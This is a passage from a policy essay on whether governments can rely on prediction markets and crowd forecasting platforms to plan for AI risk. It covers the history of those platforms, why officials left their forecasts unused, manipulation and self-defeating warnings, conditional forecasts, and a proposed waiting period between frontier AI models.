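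On 28 July 2003, two senators complained that a Pentagon project would let people bet on terrorist attacks. Senator Ron Wyden called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism", according to *A Case for Terror Futures?* (2003). The defense secretary cancelled the project the next morning. Hanson says the accusation was false and that nobody in Congress had checked it with the team. But the complaint had some basis, because a sample screen on the project's website listed the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack as possible topics. An agency that plans to use a market on deaths caused by AI should expect the same reaction and explain the market's purpose before critics describe it.

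American intelligence agencies had already started another prediction market by 2010, this time on a classified network. It used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest, which makes it the closest official equivalent to Manifold. About 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report that these forecasts were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Yet one official estimated that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports before its funding ran out in 2020.

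The agencies also sponsored a public forecasting tournament from 2010 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, calculated that its best forecasts were about 34% more accurate than the classified market's, according to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals, and none knew of any attempt to use such poll forecasts in a finished report.

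Britain opened its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020, and it is run by the office that oversees British intelligence assessment. A year later, The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* counted more than 10,000 forecasts from 1,300 people, including staff from 41 government departments. That is good participation for a voluntary scheme, but it doesn't show that the forecasts changed any minister's decision. The office also ran joint questions on AI and other subjects with an American platform, INFER, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *INFER x Cosmic Bazaar Collaboration*.

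The crowd forecasting platform INFER began as Foretell at Georgetown University, moved to the University of Maryland, and then went to RAND, a policy research organization. RAND relaunched it in September 2024, aiming to lead the world in crowd forecasts on American policy questions, according to *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024). By August 2026, RAND had closed the site to forecasters and turned it into an archive, without explaining why on the site. The RAND Forecasting Initiative reports that 3,433 people had made 200,901 forecasts on the platform and its predecessors. The archive includes the forecasters' accuracy rankings and 298 scored questions, but no record of how anyone used the forecasts.

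Recent government planning on AI has mostly avoided probabilities. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures, from a slowdown to a rapid take-off, for departments to test their policies against, but doesn't estimate how likely each one is. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models largely drafted under human direction, cites Metaculus and Manifold. It rates the general shift toward earlier dates for AGI as a highly robust signal and any specific date as a weak one. No published safety framework from a major AI company appears to rely on a forecast from either platform.

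### Why accurate forecasts went unused

The former chief technology officer of Metaculus writes in Asterisk that the site has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years "with minimal institutional impact". The author thinks the main problem now is getting forecasts to people who will use them, and argues that people will prefer to ask a chatbot, which can explain its reasoning and answer follow-up questions. The author sells AI forecasts and so has a financial interest in this argument, but the experience of the intelligence agencies supports the complaint that institutions make little use of forecasts.

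Samotin and colleagues sorted their interviewees' answers into five possible explanations:

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Analysts had no career reason to use the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them | 60% |
| Decision-makers weren't interested in numerical probabilities | 56% |
| People didn't know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| The platforms were hard to use | 8% |
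| People didn't trust methods they couldn't follow | 8% |

The researchers found most of these people through earlier forecasting projects, so the sample leaves out officials who had never heard of the platforms. Still, even people who knew the forecasts well thought accuracy alone would not get the forecasts used. Some said analysts feared having a record of their own mistakes. One analyst had assumed the people using the market were bored and "did not have an actual job".

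One interviewee argued that most major foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That is often true, because the difference matters only when the probability that would change the decision lies between those two numbers. Forecasting teams could avoid a lot of wasted work by asking decision-makers for that threshold before writing the question.

Written reasons for a forecast help too, but they haven't been enough. One interviewee thought decision-makers struggled with probabilities that came without an explanation. INFER closed even though its forecasters had written 183,752 rationales, about nine for every ten forecasts.

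Many interviewees wanted a senior official to champion the forecasts, since analysts would supply them if someone important asked. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes a formal process for turning policy questions into forecasting questions and including the results in regular intelligence briefings. Such a process would be less likely to end when a supportive official changes jobs.

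### When people gain by moving the number

If officials start to rely on a forecast, some people will have a reason to manipulate it. The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned in 2003 that manipulation of the Policy Analysis Market could create "a false sense of security or an equally false sense of alarm" (quoted in Rasooly and Rozzi). AI companies and their critics could both benefit from distorting a market on AI risk.

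Suppose a safety rule applies whenever a Manifold market on an AI incident is above 20%, and the price is 22%. In the thin market described earlier, an opponent of the rule could push the price down to 19% for about 182 mana, or less than $2 at 100 mana to the dollar. A large AI company would gain far more than that by avoiding even a one-day delay. Using the average price over a month would help only a little, because in the price-shock experiment on Manifold, other traders had reversed less than a third of a push after 30 days.

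Officials can make manipulation harder by using the median of three or more sources, which stays within the range of the other forecasts even if someone distorts one. They can also ask a closed panel for forecasts, as the intelligence agencies did on their classified network, though such a panel is smaller and its members may think alike. The most reliable protection is to have a person examine the number before it has any legal effect. Someone who has to justify a decision in writing is likely to notice if one account moved the price overnight.

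### When a warning prevents what it predicts

A useful warning can look wrong because it led people to prevent the harm. If forecasters give an AI incident a 30% chance and the government responds with safeguards that prevent it, their squared error is 0.09, while someone who gave it a 10% chance has an error of 0.01. DARPA's *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003) raised a version of this problem by questioning whether people would keep trading once the authorities used the market to stop attacks.

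If traders expect the government to act on their forecast, they will account for that, which can leave the forecast with no stable value. Suppose the risk is 30% if a regulator does nothing and 10% if it imposes safeguards, and the regulator has promised to act whenever the forecast is above 20%. A forecast of 30% would make the regulator act, lowering the risk to 10%, but a forecast of 10% would lead it to do nothing, leaving the risk at 30%. Traders might settle near 20%, unsure whether the regulator will act. That forecast would reflect the regulator's threshold and give almost no information about how dangerous AI is.

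Officials should ask forecasters how high the risk would be if the government added no new safeguards, and cancel the question if it adds them. Forecasters then don't have to guess how the government will respond, and they don't lose points when it prevents a disaster they predicted. But they earn nothing on a cancelled question, so they have little reason to work on it if they expect the government to act. Officials should also record what they did after each warning and any near misses, because when they act on a warning, the absence of a disaster is only weak evidence that the warning was wrong.

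Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives the example of Moore's Law, an observation about the growth of computing power that chipmakers adopted as a target. An official date for AGI could similarly attract investment and speed up development. This is a reason for a government to publish several scenarios instead of a single date.

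Sudden moves in a forecast need particular care. *Price as Focal Point* compares two events in the 2024 presidential campaign that each raised Donald Trump's price on Polymarket by about 11 percentage points. Only two points of the rise after the June debate remained four hours later, whereas all of the rise after the July assassination attempt on Trump remained. Waiting a few hours would have shown which rise would last, but only because Polymarket's election market was heavily traded.

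### Forecasts that depend on a policy

Officials usually care more about whether a policy would make a disaster less likely than about how likely the disaster is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* therefore recommends conditional questions about what will happen if the government adopts a policy and what will happen if it doesn't. The designers of the Policy Analysis Market likewise wanted traders to forecast how moving American troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there.

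The difference between two such forecasts isn't necessarily the policy's effect, because governments adopt policies for reasons. Suppose AI may turn out to be either very dangerous or much less so, and a licensing law would halve the risk of a major incident in both cases:

| | AI is very dangerous | AI is less dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this case | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 10% |
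| Risk of an incident without the law | 40% | 5% |
| Risk of an incident with the law | 20% | 2.5% |

Perfectly accurate forecasters would put the risk at 16% if the law passes and 8% if it doesn't. An official could conclude that the law doubles the risk, when the law actually halves it. The law passes mostly when AI is very dangerous, so its passage is evidence that the danger is high.

One good way to deal with this is to ask the question separately for each level of danger. For example, forecasters could estimate the risk with and without the law, assuming that a model has passed a named test of hacking ability. If the test identified the dangerous case perfectly, the estimates would be 20% with the law and 40% without it, which would show the law's true effect. In practice the test would make some mistakes, so some of the distortion would remain.

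The other option is to decide at random. Parliaments won't pass laws this way, but a regulator that can audit only half of all AI developers this year could choose them at random. The forecast number of incidents would then differ between audited and unaudited developers only because of the audits.

Conditional questions also need forecasters who are willing to answer them. According to Asterisk, Metaculus tried them, but readers didn't take them up and forecasters faced serious technical barriers. An official who needs a conditional forecast will probably have to pay a panel for it.

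### Reviews, plans and binding rules

How good a forecast needs to be depends on what will happen because of it.

| Use | Cost of a false alarm | What the forecast needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a review | A few days of staff time | It should usually move when something important happens |
| Informing a plan | Money spent too early or on the wrong thing | Criteria that fit the decision, figures for several deadlines, and other evidence beside it |
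| Triggering a binding rule | Large costs for companies, and probably lawsuits | Clear settlement, strong resistance to manipulation, and a good record on similar questions equally far ahead |

Metaculus and the busier Manifold markets are already good enough to prompt a review. A review that costs $20,000 and has a one-in-100 chance of leading to a change worth $5 million is worth holding. A department could agree to review its AI plans whenever Metaculus' median date for general AI has moved by a year since the last review. That rule would have triggered a review between March and October 2026, when the median date became nearly two years earlier.

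Planners can use a forecast to estimate how much a delay would raise the risk of acting too late. Suppose a new regulator takes two years to set up. On Metaculus' figures from late October 2026, general AI has about a 32% chance of arriving by December 2028, when a regulator started now would be ready, and a 41% chance by December 2029. Starting a year later would therefore add about nine percentage points to the chance that general AI arrives before the regulator is ready.

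The LEAP expert panel puts the chance of a system that outperforms professionals at desk work at about 20% by 2039, which suggests an increase of only about 1.5 points. If starting a year early costs $10 million and being ready in time would avert a loss of $1 billion, the threshold is one point, and both sources support starting now. If starting early costs $50 million, the threshold rises to five points, and only Metaculus' forecast supports starting now.

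Forecasts can add estimates of likelihood to the British government's scenarios. The scenarios are useful for finding weaknesses in a policy, and a department should prepare for some of them even if they are unlikely, as armed forces do for wars. But a department with a limited budget has to decide which to prepare for first, and it can't do that sensibly without some idea of how likely each one is.

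No current AI forecast is good enough to trigger a binding rule. Suppose a government had written a law that applied whenever Metaculus' median date for general AI was before 2031. The law would have applied in February 2025, lapsed by that October and applied again a year later, while AI kept improving. Companies couldn't have planned around it, and anyone who wanted to change whether it applied could have recruited forecasters to move the median.

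Governments can still require officials to respond to a forecast without dictating what the response must be. Samotin and colleagues found that 60% of their interviewees thought intelligence analysts should have to mention crowd forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents expected analysts to treat the requirement as a box to tick. That is a real danger, but a short explanation takes little time to write and would give a later inquiry a record to examine.

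### A waiting period before the next model

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed rules for leading AI developers, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Evaluators could use that time to look for dangerous behavior.

Suppose each wait costs $2 billion in delayed products and research, and the AI disaster it is meant to prevent would do $100 billion in damage. Under the threshold rule, each wait is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of that disaster by at least two percentage points. With two waits a year from 2027 through 2035, the reductions would have to add up to 36 points. But LEAP's experts put the total chance of an AI event that does that much damage or kills at least 50 people by 2035 at only about one in three.

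The $2 billion figure is invented, and a lower cost would make the wait easier to justify. But if the figure is roughly right, only preventing much worse disasters could justify the wait, and platform forecasts deserve the least weight on those disasters. The decision depends most on how much a 90-day wait would reduce the risk. A regulator would learn more about that from what evaluators have found in the first three months of testing earlier models than from Metaculus or Manifold.

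The platforms could still help the regulator decide when to hold reviews. If forecasters suddenly expect AI to automate research much sooner, the regulator should check whether 90 days is still long enough to test a model.

Play-money forecasts could also help with planning. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to a fictional tree that takes a whole day to say hello. A government that expects to need evaluators in 2028 has to start hiring and training them well before then, and forecasts for several deadlines would help it decide how many to hire each year.

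The start of each wait should depend on tests of the model. By then the model exists, so evaluators can measure what it does. A forecast would add little, and the developer's employees could trade on what they know. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests two signs that should make governments reconsider their assumptions: AI completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research.

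The first sign shows how quickly such a trigger can go out of date. RAND published it in April 2026, and the Government Office for Science cites Epoch AI evidence from the same month that AI could already do some coding tasks that take weeks. The second sign better fits the purpose of the waiting period, but only the developers can measure it directly, and RAND expects them to be reluctant to share the figures. A law that used it would have to make developers report the share of research they have automated and let outside inspectors check the figure.
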